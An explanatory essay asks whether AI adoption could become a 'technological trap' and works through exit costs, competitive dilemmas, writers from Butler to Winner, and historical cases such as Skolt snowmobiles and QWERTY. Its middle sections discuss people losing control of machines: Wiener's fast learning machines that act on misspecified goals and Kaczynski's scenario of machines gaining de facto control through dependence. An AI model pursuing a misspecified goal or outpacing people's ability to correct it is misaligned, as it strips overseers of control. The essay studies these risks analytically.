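# Can accelerating technology trap its creators? AI dependence and the social risks of an economy run largely by AI

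## What is a technological trap, and who are the creators it could catch?

In a technological trap, each step in adopting a technology looks good, but the adopters end up worse off and by then find it too hard to go back. Writers have found such traps in hunting, irrigation, fossil fuels and nuclear weapons. AI could create another if the people who build AI systems, or who hand their work over to them, come to regret it but find it too hard to reverse. One worry is that acceleration, a rise in the rate of technological progress rather than in its level, leaves people less time to see where each step leads. Others think slowing down is the greater danger, because it delays any good the technology would do.

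Most AI systems now in wide use are large language models or programs built around them. Engineers train a model on a great deal of text, and often on images and sound, until it predicts well what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. A user types a request and the model produces, for example, a summary of a contract or a piece of working software. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's accounts. Given a goal, it works step by step, using the result of each step to choose the next, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each one. This difference matters for traps because a firm that uses a chat program still employs the person who typed the question, whereas a firm that hands the whole task to an agent may eventually employ nobody who can do it. An AI-dominated economy, in which AI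 systems do most of the work and make most of the routine decisions, does not exist yet, but it would result if most firms handed over their work in this way.

### Two older terms

The nearest older term is "progress trap", which the historian and novelist Ronald Wright defines in *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?* (2019) as "a chain of successes which, upon reaching a certain scale, leads to disaster". Wright made the term widely known with his 2004 Massey Lectures, a Canadian series, and the resulting book, *A Short History of Progress*. The phrase had already appeared in the headline of a May 1975 Associated Press story about Brazil's conflict between economic development and ecological health, and *Der Spiegel* applied the German equivalent to medicine in 1989.

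In Wright's account, whether progress becomes a trap depends on its scale. Canongate, a publisher of the book, gives his example on its website: Palaeolithic hunters who learned to kill two mammoths instead of one had made progress, but those who drove a herd of 200 over a cliff had made too much. In Sumer, in what is now Iraq, irrigation fed one of the first civilizations but eventually turned its fields into salty desert. Wright extends the pattern to the present, and Common Dreams (2013) quotes him on an industrial machine so dependent on expansion that "we do not know how to make do with less". However, his cases are nearly all ecological, and he chose them from societies that fell. He also grants that the early collapses were local and that civilization carried on, often by moving to land that was not yet worn out.

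James Burke, a British science broadcaster, meant something else by "technology trap" in *The Trigger Effect* (1978), the first episode of his television series *Connections*. On 9 November 1965 a relay at a power station at Niagara reacted to a rise in load, the overload spread from line to line, and 30 million people in the north-east of North America lost their electricity. Some 800,000 of them were in the New York subway, where passengers on one train waited five hours before they could walk out. Burke then imagines a city dweller who flees a longer blackout and finds an empty farm. The tractor has no fuel, the pumps and the milking parlour have no power, and if an old plough turns up in a shed the newcomer does not know how to use it. Burke's trap is helplessness when a network fails. (The economist Carl Frey has since used the same phrase for almost the reverse, a society that stays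 poor because it blocks new machines.)

### Four conditions

Wright's term covers harm from too much success and Burke's covers helplessness without the machine. A trap of the kind people fear from AI would need some of both. It would meet four conditions:

1. Each step of adoption is attractive to whoever takes it.
2. The harm appears later, or falls on other people.
3. The exit cost grows with use. Exit cost means everything it would cost to stop using the technology, including rebuilding the skills and staff it replaced.
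4. Foreseeing the harm does not by itself stop adoption.

The first two go back to behavioural psychology. In *Social Traps* (1973), John Platt compared certain social situations to a fish trap, because people or whole societies start in a direction they later find unpleasant or lethal and see no easy way to back out. He attributed this to people responding to immediate, personal rewards, while the damage comes later or falls on the group. Smoking is one of his examples of delayed damage. For damage to the group, he uses the common pasture from Garrett Hardin's essay on the "tragedy of the commons", where every owner profits from adding another cow until the grass is gone.

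The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Wright says that people seldom see the danger before it is too late, and Platt also counts ignorance as one kind of trap. But if ignorance were the only problem, a good forecast would solve it, and AI has had many forecasts. Platt's best example of people continuing even though they see the danger is a party game that Martin Shubik invented. The host auctions a dollar, bids rise in steps of five cents, and the two highest bidders must both pay although only the top one gets the dollar. Suppose a rival has bid a dollar and you have bid 95 cents. You lose 95 cents if you stop, but only five if you bid $1.05 and win. So you raise, and your rival then faces the same calculation one step higher. In a trial with play money, the bidding reached $4 before the players tired of it.

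Platt says that warning people beforehand helps in such games, as does offering to split the profit while the bids are still low. For the common pasture, he points to fish and game commissions, which sell licences and set bag limits. The fourth condition is therefore only that foresight alone is not enough and the rewards must also change.

*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar test to the whole planet, including AI. It looks for practices that began as useful adaptations, harm human well-being, and have some mechanism that hinders escape. It lists 14 and judges that 12 might already be in the last of four phases, when escape becomes very hard. One of the two exceptions is "technological autonomy", meaning reliance on automation that drifts away from human needs. The paper places it in the second or third phase, when a practice is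 spreading worldwide and the first signs of harm may still be hidden. This cautious rating rests on thin evidence. Only three of the researchers made the ratings, the paper describes the exercise as a first step, and the workshops behind it ended in 2022, before today's AI agents. The test is also looser than the four conditions. It accepts harm that is only hypothesized, and its mechanism for hindering escape from AI is that inventions rarely vanish once made. But a firm can still be free to switch a system off even if the knowledge of how to build it lasts for ever.

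### Dependence and accidents

Dependence means relying on a technology so much that losing it would do serious harm. Electricity fits that description, as Burke's blackout showed, but people with electricity are far better off than people without it, so they have no reason to give it up. Dependence becomes a trap only if continuing to use the technology is also harmful. Platt makes a related point that a working society needs thousands of self-sustaining social habits just to supply food and goods. A hospital that cannot run without its AI system is dependent on it, but to call the hospital trapped, one would need evidence that it does worse with the system than it would have done without it.

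Traps also differ from accidents, in which the machine does something its makers did not intend and a better machine or a more careful engineer would have prevented it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish accidents and deliberate misuse from structural risks, where a technology works as intended but does damage by changing the incentives around it. Traps are structural risks. Their test is whether the danger would have been mostly removed if one person or firm had behaved differently. If so, the risk was an accident or a misuse, and if the danger would have stayed about the same, it was structural.

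Real cases can be both. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make their car look worse than its competitors.

Catalogues of AI risk have no category for traps. The largest, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*, holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. It lists the elements of a trap separately: overreliance, loss of human agency, the devaluation of human effort, and competition between developers. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture how risks interact. A trap is one such interaction. For instance, competition can push a firm to automate, and the loss of skill can then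 keep it from turning back.

### What it costs to leave

A hypothetical firm shows how exit cost works. The firm adopts an AI system and gains 10 a year from it, in arbitrary units. Some years later, it finds that the system's errors also cost it 12 a year in compensation to customers. The firm is now 2 a year worse off than with its old human process, so it would gain 2 a year by dropping the system.

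Whether the firm leaves depends on the upfront cost. If the experienced staff are still there and restoring the human process costs 5, leaving pays for itself in 2.5 years. If the staff have gone and the firm must spend 40 to recruit and train new people, it takes 20 years. Even that overstates the case for leaving, because money later is worth less than money now. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a gain of 2 a year for ever is worth 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 today, so the firm would only just break even. At any higher rate, its managers would be right to stay with a system that loses them money every year.

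The harm is the same in both cases and only the exit cost differs, so evidence on how quickly firms let staff and skills go matters as much as evidence on how well AI performs. A trap requires a losing position that the firm cannot afford to leave, but the firm need not regret its original decision. If it gained 50 over five good years before the harm began, losses of 2 a year would take 25 years to cancel that gain.

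### When the harm falls on someone else

So far the firm has paid for all the damage itself. Suppose instead that the firm bears 7 of the 12 and other people bear 5. The firm now gains 3 a year, so it will keep the system even if leaving is free, although everyone together still loses 2. Economists call the 5 an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

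When two parties harm each other in this way, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out such a game on colleagues in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two suspects held apart by the police. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep quiet than if both inform.

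Two competing firms that each earn 10 a year face the same structure. Adopting AI raises a firm's own profit by 3 and lowers its rival's by 4. In each cell, the first number is firm A's profit and the second is firm B's.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A adopts** | 13, 6 | 9, 9 |

If B doesn't adopt, A earns 13 by adopting and 10 by not adopting. If B adopts, A earns 9 by adopting and 6 by not adopting. A therefore earns 3 more by adopting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both adopt and earn 9 each, though they would have earned 10 each if neither had. A firm that then went back alone would lose another 3 a year. If both went back, each would earn 1 more a year, so with an exit cost of 5 each, they would take five years to recover it.

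Both firms lose from adopting together only if the damage to the rival, *e*, is larger than the private gain, *g*. If *e* were 2, both would end on 11, and competition would have pushed them into an outcome that is good for both. Determining which case applies to AI requires data that the table doesn't contain.

The number of players also matters. If a hundred firms play and each adopter's damage of 4 is spread over the 99 others, a firm that holds back gives up 3 and spares each of the others about 0.04. This is a small example of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about one actor's behaviour. But the dilemma in the table is a single round, and real competitors meet repeatedly. Platt reports that students who played such games repeatedly for real money tended to settle into either steady cooperation or steady conflict, and that the first few rounds seemed to determine which.

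### Three groups of creators

"Creators" can mean three different groups, and a trap would take a different form for each.

For AI developers, the companies that build the models, the attractive step is to build the next, more capable model. The harm is the risk from unsafe systems, and all the developers might prefer to move more slowly because of it. A developer that stops alone mainly risks losing its position, since customers, researchers and investors may move to its rivals. This is close to the situation in the table above, except that part of the harm would fall on people who are not players.

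The second group is the firms and workers who build AI into production. A firm is trapped when, as in the worked example, an AI system performs worse than expected after the people who could replace it have left. Workers, however, risk losing skill and bargaining power, and their employer often decides whether to adopt AI. A firm can therefore benefit from a system that leaves its staff worse off, and in that case the firm is not trapped.

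The third group is humanity as a whole, which could lose influence over the economy, the culture and the state. Firms and governments take each step for their own reasons, and nobody decides on humanity's behalf. A firm that has lost its skilled people can try to hire others from outside, but humanity has nowhere else to find them. Leaving the trap would also need agreement among parties, many of whom still gain by staying in it.

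The interests of the three groups can conflict. A business that cannot leave its AI supplier is a dependable customer for the developer. A race that developers would like to escape may bring their customers better systems at lower prices, at least for a time.

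## How did earlier writers argue that people could lose control of their machines?

The idea that machines could trap humanity as a whole is much older than computers. Its boldest version, the thesis of autonomous technology, is that technical systems develop by their own requirements and human aims adapt to them. Most of the writers behind the thesis argued that ordinary facts about work, repair, speed and competition could be enough to trap people, even if machines had no ambitions of their own.

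### Servants who cannot leave

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. His first premise is that machines evolve, as watches did from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, because people keep building the ones that serve them best. His second is that machines improve far faster than living things. His third is that people already feed machines, repair them and build their successors, and that more people devote their lives to this work every day. He concludes that machines will eventually rule, and that people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

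Butler then calls, half in satire, for the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". In other words, people would already lose so much by giving up machines that nobody would consider it.

But this proves only that people depend on machines. Butler expects people to be "probably better off" under the machines than in their present wild state, and if he is right, they have no reason to end the arrangement. He also asks about giving up all machines at once, but a society can drop one and keep the rest. Finally, machines need people to maintain them and build new ones, which gives people some protection. Butler admits that this protection might not last, because people have an interest in making machines that could one day reproduce without help.

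Butler recalled in a preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the people of a country have destroyed most of their machines after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The treatise adds that machines improve through competition, as animals do. Animals struggle with one another and the weaker ones die. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them, and anyone who fails to adopt the better machine falls behind those who do. An owner therefore has a reason to improve machines even if he dislikes where they are heading, much like the two competing firms that both adopt AI and both end up poorer.

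Butler also presents the opposing argument through another writer in the novel, who sees machines as extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, so having more machines makes a person more capable. This is a good answer as long as people can direct their machines, but the later writers mostly discuss what happens when they cannot.

### Dependence without understanding

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is a short story about people who live alone in underground rooms. One worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. When it breaks down, they die because they can neither repair it nor live without it.

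In Forster's story, the people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and the better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours'. Meanwhile, the alternatives to the Machine disappear. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need on the surface, and almost nobody minds because almost nobody wants to go there. The airships still fly, nearly empty, because keeping up the service is easier than stopping it.

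Then small faults appear. Vashti, the main character, hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, the system that repairs everything else. The committee promises a repair that never comes, and in time she accepts the sighs as part of the melody. Her neighbours also get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water, so people no longer treat the faults as warnings. Nobody can get used to the next failure, when the beds do not arrive, but by then the Mending Apparatus also needs repair.

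People lose the ability to repair the Machine long before they lose its services. As long as the automatic repairs work, nothing in daily life reveals this loss, whereas Burke's stranded city dweller knew that the electricity had failed.

As a forecast, the story depends on convenient assumptions. There is only one Machine, it has no competitor, and its central power station is in France, where people in Sumatra cannot help. Real industries usually have rival suppliers, spare equipment and engineers whose job is to find faults. Nor is a short story evidence of how often such a decline happens. Forster does give investigators something specific to check, which is whether complaints still reach a person who understands the system and can change it.

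### Control that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he treats control as feedback. A driver watches the road, turns the wheel, sees the result and corrects it. The driver needs timely information as well as working arms. Wiener compares people who lack this information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

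His argument has three premises:

1. People control a machine only if they understand what it is doing in time to correct it.
2. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
3. When a machine learns, its designers and operators lose sight of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.

It follows that people may not know they should turn a machine off until the damage is done. Wiener grants that people may be able to understand any machine they build sooner or later. His worry is about "later". We can write his condition for control, though he does not, as

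time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

An off switch shortens only the time it takes to stop a machine once someone has decided to stop it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener points out that if the boy had needed to look up the spell for stopping the broom in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

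His commercial example is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a hypothetical case, a factory that makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000 has 7.2 million left over after 180 days. If a faster machine doubles production and sales stay the same, the surplus after 180 days is 25.2 million, three and a half times as large.

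In the warehouse example, a cheap counter would have warned the owner within days, and automation can speed up feedback as well as production. However, a counter only helps with harms that somebody thought of counting. Wiener therefore also requires that the purpose people put into a fast machine be what they really want. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener imagines a military version in which a machine learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

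Wiener had a working example of the third premise, a program IBM had developed to play checkers (draughts). It scored possible moves by weighting factors such as piece value, then reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concludes that the makers of learning machines do not have fully effective control over them.

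Wiener connects this to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, and Wiener thinks the two do not go together. He suggests that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman must often have directed his master's actions. This argument is weaker than the one about time, because a very able assistant could still want to obey. But an owner who relies on an assistant's superior judgement has trouble checking it, so he has to trust that the assistant is obeying him.

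Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer, directly or through rules the programmer specified. This would be a strong reply if Wiener had predicted a rebellion, but the apprentice's broom has no will either and does exactly what the boy told it to do. The dispute is mainly about whether people can see the consequences of a machine's instructions in time, which Samuel's point about the source of those instructions doesn't settle.

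Samuel's argument from the historical record was stronger. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified" and said that computers had contributed greatly to progress. That is fair evidence about the first twenty years, but it is less useful on the bottle factory, because Samuel also notes that the automatic factory did not yet fully exist and that computers had mostly stored and processed information. In a bank or an archive of that period, people usually handled a computer's output before anyone acted on it, and AI agents remove some of those people.

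In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener blamed people rather than machines. He described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness", because people had not thought about what machines can and cannot do. Unlike his premises about speed, this is a failing that people could correct.

### Technique, drift and the need for more machines

Butler, Forster and Wiener saw the problem in machines and the people around them. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, extended the argument to every efficient method. In *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964, he used "technique" to mean all the methods that people have rationally worked out for the greatest efficiency, in administration and advertising as much as in factories.

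Ellul argues that calculation can usually identify the most efficient method in a field, and that anyone who refuses that method loses to those who use it. Each new method, he says, also causes problems that only further methods can solve. People still appear to choose, but they only record the result of the calculation. In this sense technique directs itself. Ellul even claims that technique "cannot be otherwise than totalitarian" (quoted in Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, 1977), because it can be fully efficient only if it controls everything relevant.

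Ellul's argument rests on a weak premise, that each field has one most efficient method. A hospital can rank treatments by cost, years of life saved or waiting time, and each measure may favor a different treatment. Somebody chooses the measure, and other people can dispute that choice. Ellul himself allowed, in his foreword to the American edition, that people could still disrupt the process if enough of them recognized the threat and decided to act.

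Winner, an American political theorist, bases his argument on what machines need in order to work, not on any hidden force. Anyone who chooses a machine to get a result must also supply everything the machine requires, or it will be useless. Winner calls this the technological imperative. A car, for example, needs factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. He quotes the economic historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, in which textile machines increased the demand for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Industry built railways and steamships to move all these goods, and these also needed iron and coal.

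This "must" is conditional, because people who no longer want the result can give up the means. But Winner observes that people forget the condition once their survival or comfort depends on the machine. A society that runs its basic activities on electricity comes to regard power stations as a necessity and anyone who questions them as foolish or malicious. The linked parts also make a machine harder to give up. Giving up the car now means replacing the fuel suppliers, the repair trade and the roads as well.

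His second idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a school buys a test that a machine can mark, then gradually teaches what that test can measure. This makes a trap hard to detect, because a school that judges itself by its test scores will conclude that the machine is working well.

Winner uses the word "drift" for the process in which many people and firms adopt technologies for narrow reasons, the technologies interact, and the result is one that nobody chose. When a badly built supertanker breaks up on the rocks, decades of decisions about ships, companies and fuel have led to the spill, yet most people affected do not remember anyone consulting them. He takes another example from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps of Finland, who adopted snowmobiles for herding reindeer and did not foresee what this would do to their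 society.

Drift is also a problem for democratic politics. Winner argues that people who lose from a new technology often discover that they had a stake in it only after the change has happened, when they can ask for compensation but no longer for a different outcome. This challenges the usual theory, in which people who would suffer from a change organize and bargain against it.

Winner does not put all of this down to ignorance. Nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, an idea he traces back to the Athenian poet Solon, but people could easily have anticipated the rising noise of cities and limited it. He thinks they didn't because modern societies treat open-ended results as the whole point of innovation. They expect the pleasant surprises and put up with the unpleasant ones in return. Winner calls this "a voluntary determinism". It comes close to the hardest condition of a trap,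 that foresight alone does not stop adoption, but he is describing a general attitude and does not test it against cases where societies did impose limits.

### The argument Joy took from Kaczynski

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a late version of this argument to a wide audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He quoted a passage about dependence on machines from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy had been disturbed to learn that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He called the crimes murderous but thought the reasoning needed an answer.

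The passage supposes that intelligent machines come to do everything better than people. As society grows more complicated, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines are then effectively in control, although nobody gave them power on purpose and they did not seize it. People cannot switch the machines off because they depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

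Every step except the last is attractive, which is why people still discuss the argument despite its author's reputation. But it has two gaps. First, if the machines' decisions do bring better results, people are dependent but well off, as they are with electricity. They are trapped only if the decisions stop serving them, which might happen if, as Wiener feared, the machines' purposes are badly chosen. The second gap also appears in Butler's letter. Switching off everything at once would be suicide for a modern city even now, but engineers take single systems out of service every day. The conclusion holds only if the machines are so tightly linked that no part can stop alone, and whether AI will be like that depends on how people build it.

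The passage also predicts that if people keep control of their machines, a tiny elite will control the large systems and will no longer need everyone else's work.

### Do machines have a path of their own?

Critics accuse this tradition of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path and society follows. Sociologists of the "social construction of technology" school made the most detailed reply. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker study the early bicycle. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled model as exciting, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous, and makers tried many designs to satisfy these groups. Makers first offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists mocked it until it proved faster. Nothing in the machinery determined which problem the bicycle had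 to solve, though its modern form seems inevitable in hindsight.

This is damaging to Ellul, whose argument requires each field to have a single most efficient method. It is less damaging to Winner, who explicitly rejects the picture of a "law-bounded process" and describes currents of innovation that move in many directions. In a later essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), he objected that studies of this kind follow the groups that shaped a device and neglect both the people who had no say in it and the device's later effects on people. The bicycle is also an easy case, because a cyclist who regrets buying one can sell it and walk instead.

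The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two sides. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared how Berlin, Chicago and London built their electricity supply. Engineers in all three had much the same technology, yet London's local politics preserved many small suppliers while a single company came to dominate Chicago. Society shaped these systems when they were young. But as a system grows, it acquires trained staff, expensive equipment, suppliers, regulations and customers, all suited to its present form. Hughes called the result momentum, and argued that as systems gain it they become less open to social influence and do more to shape the society around them.

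His example from German chemistry shows how this works. The firm BASF learned to combine hydrogen with nitrogen under high pressure to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. When the war ended, the firm had the plant and engineers who knew the process, so it looked for other uses, first methanol and then petrol made from coal. The Depression and cheap oil made the petrol unprofitable. By then IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, had invested so much in the process that it was reluctant to abandon it, and in 1933 it agreed with Hitler's government to expand production in return for guaranteed sales. In Hughes's account, the managers still had a choice, but fifteen years of earlier choices had made one option much more attractive than the rest.

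The idea that technologies gain momentum fits the evidence better than the idea that they follow a fixed path, because it explains why bicycles and early power networks took different forms while mature industries resist change. It also allows for a large enough shock, such as an oil crisis, to redirect even an old system. But people can steer a technology most easily when they know least about its effects, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

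These writers describe several ways people could lose control of machines that don't want anything. The broom and the bottle factory both do what they were instructed to do, and competition or habit drives the process. None of the writers gives a way to tell when control has been lost. Hughes's momentum has no units, unlike momentum in physics, so nobody can say how much of it makes a system too hard to redirect. Wiener comes closest to offering a measure. A bank, for example, could compare how long its staff take to notice that an automated system is misjudging loans with how fast the system grants them. Forster's story suggests counting the people who could still repair a system if its automatic repairs failed.

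## Have earlier technologies trapped the societies that adopted them?

We have no way to measure momentum, so history is the next best test. A technology is a trap if each step in adopting it is attractive, its harm comes later or falls on other people, it becomes harder to give up, and people keep adopting it even when they foresee the harm. Few well-known cases clearly meet all four conditions. Writers also tend to choose technologies that ended badly, so a fair test has to include some that people gave up and some they should have adopted sooner.

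### Snowmobiles and reindeer

The Skolt Sámi, whom older writers call Skolt Lapps, lost their home territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and many of them resettled around Sevettijärvi in northern Finland. Itkonen (2018) reports in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* that all the Skolts there still used reindeer as a source of livelihood in 1951. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto could compare the community before and after the first snowmobiles arrived because he did fieldwork there in 1958–59 and again in 1967.

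In Winner's retelling of Pelto's study, a schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders wanted to do the same work faster, and they soon saw that they could do so by replacing their skis and reindeer-drawn sleds with snowmobiles.

*Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971) describes how quickly snowmobiles spread in Utsjoki, the neighbouring parish. Four wealthy and influential herders bought them in late 1962, and by 1964 they were in general use. Herders who had stayed out with their animals for weeks at a time could now drive home in the evening. In the 1968–69 season they held six main roundups instead of one or two, and sold about a third of the 5,110 reindeer they gathered. Better roads and refrigerator trucks took the meat to new markets, and prices rose.

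The harm came later. The Skolts no longer needed to spend the winter near their herds, so tame reindeer went wild again. Only an organized group of people on snowmobiles could then round them up. The herds became less fertile and shrank sharply, possibly because being chased strained pregnant females. Weather may also have contributed, since several hundred reindeer starved in Utsjoki's herding district in the spring of 1968.

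Snowmobiles were also expensive, at about $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969 plus the cost of keeping them running. Müller-Wille and Pelto call this a severe financial burden for poorer herders, who could not compete with neighbours who had a snowmobile and so had to buy one or stop herding. Many Skolt families sold animals to meet the costs and eventually had too few left to continue. Some people became wage labourers and others became unemployed, a position that had not existed in their traditional culture. The successful herders bought washing machines, telephones and chain saws. In Winner's account, a highly egalitarian society became unequal almost overnight.

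By then it was hard to go back to the old way of herding. A man on skis could not gather reindeer that had gone wild, and the Utsjoki herders had sold their draft animals to other parts of Lapland. A family that had sold its herd would have needed to buy a new one first, and the herders who had done well had no reason to go back.

The case therefore meets the first three conditions, at least for the poorer households. The fourth is harder to judge because the Skolts did not foresee what would happen. But a warning alone would probably not have saved a poor herder, who would still have had to buy a machine or leave the trade once his neighbours had bought theirs.

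By 2002 only 25 per cent of Sevettijärvi's 220 Skolts were involved in reindeer herding, which Itkonen blames on state policy as well as the snowmobile. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state paid subsidies only to owners of at least 80 reindeer, although 85 per cent of the local herders objected. Nakada (2021) points out that snowmobiles did not always transform herding so drastically, and compares how people use sleds and machines in four cases from the Russian republic of Sakha.

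Herders could also reverse some of their choices. In Utsjoki they stopped using dogs to drive reindeer into the corral, found this was a mistake, and brought the dogs back. They could do this easily because they still had dogs and knew how to work with them.

### Was farming a trap?

Farming may be the largest trap anyone has proposed. In a 1987 essay, the American scientist Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in the history of the human race. His main evidence was skeletons, such as those from Dickson Mounds in Illinois. People there who had taken up intensive maize farming had nearly 50 per cent more defects in their tooth enamel than the hunter-gatherers before them, which suggests poor nutrition in childhood. They also had about three times as many bone lesions from infection, and their estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

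These figures are hard to interpret. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a disease takes time to mark bone, so someone who dies of an infection within days leaves a healthy-looking skeleton, while someone who fights it for years leaves a damaged one. More lesions could therefore mean that more people were surviving. Estimates of life expectancy can mislead for a different reason. A village with a high birth rate buries more children, even if each child's chance of surviving is the same as before. Early farmers probably had higher birth rates, so their cemeteries can make their lives look shorter than they were.

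Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) combined skeletal measurements with ancient DNA from 167 Europeans so that they could account for inherited differences in height. The early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than expected from their genes. This also supports the view that their health was worse, although height is only one sign of health and the sample is small for a whole continent.

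There is stronger evidence that farming was hard to give up. Farming can feed many more people than hunting and gathering on the same land, and populations grew to use the extra food. Suppose a valley's population grows by only 0.1 per cent a year. Nobody would notice the growth from one year to the next, but after about 700 years the valley would have twice as many people. If hunting and gathering could feed only the original number, half the people would have to leave or starve before the rest could go back to it.

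People sometimes did give up growing crops where populations were thin. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in *Did Neolithic Farming Fail?* (2012) that after a few centuries of growing cereals, many people in Britain largely abandoned them for livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts. Cereal farming became important there again only in the Bronze Age. Britain's population seems to have fallen by the time people made the change, which fits the idea that population growth is what stops people from going back.

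It is less clear whether farming meets the other conditions. Archaeologists disagree about whether people took it up because it was attractive or because wild food was running short. The change also took so many generations that nobody could have foreseen the result and continued anyway. Whether farming made people worse off depends on the period considered. It may have harmed people for thousands of years, but it made possible the societies where people now live far longer than hunter-gatherers did.

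### How a technology gets locked in

Lock-in occurs when past adoption makes a technology the best choice for each new user, even if everyone would be better off with an alternative. In a 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how lock-in can start by accident. In his model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, perhaps because more repair shops open or users can exchange files with more people.

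Some numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose half of all users naturally prefer technology A. They value it at 20 plus one for each earlier adopter, and they value technology B at 10 plus one for each earlier adopter. The other half have the opposite tastes. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, a user who prefers A will still switch to B when

10 + *b* > 20 + *a*, or *b* − *a* > 10.

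People follow their own tastes until one technology leads by more than 10 users. After that, everyone picks the leader, so its lead can only grow. If the two kinds of user arrive in random order, the lead moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. It will eventually reach 11, on average after 121 adopters. By then B might have 66 users and A 55. The next user who prefers A would get 75 from A and 76 from B, so they would choose B. A could have won if the users had arrived in a different order.

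This shows that chance can decide the winner, but not that the wrong technology won, since half the users wanted B in the first place. Arthur uses another example, in which all users have the same tastes, to show that the wrong technology can win. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and 20 after 100 adoptions. B is worth only 4 to the first adopter but would be worth 34 after 100 adoptions of its own. The first person sensibly picks A, which makes A even better for the second person, and so on, so nobody ever picks B.

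If those hundred people all moved together, each would gain overall as long as they lost less than 14 in making the move. Anyone who moved alone would give up 20 to get 4. An authority that can move everyone at once can therefore break this kind of lock-in. Sweden did this on 3 September 1967, when it moved all its drivers from the left side of the road to the right.

The most famous test of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that it had survived although a better design existed. August Dvorak had introduced a rival layout in 1932 that put the most common letters on the middle row. According to David, US Navy experiments had shown that faster typing on it would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. But typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists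 knew how to use them.

This version has spread widely. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a standard textbook on how new ideas spread, presents it as fact and claims that QWERTY makes people work about twenty times harder than necessary. None of the typing tests supports a figure close to that.

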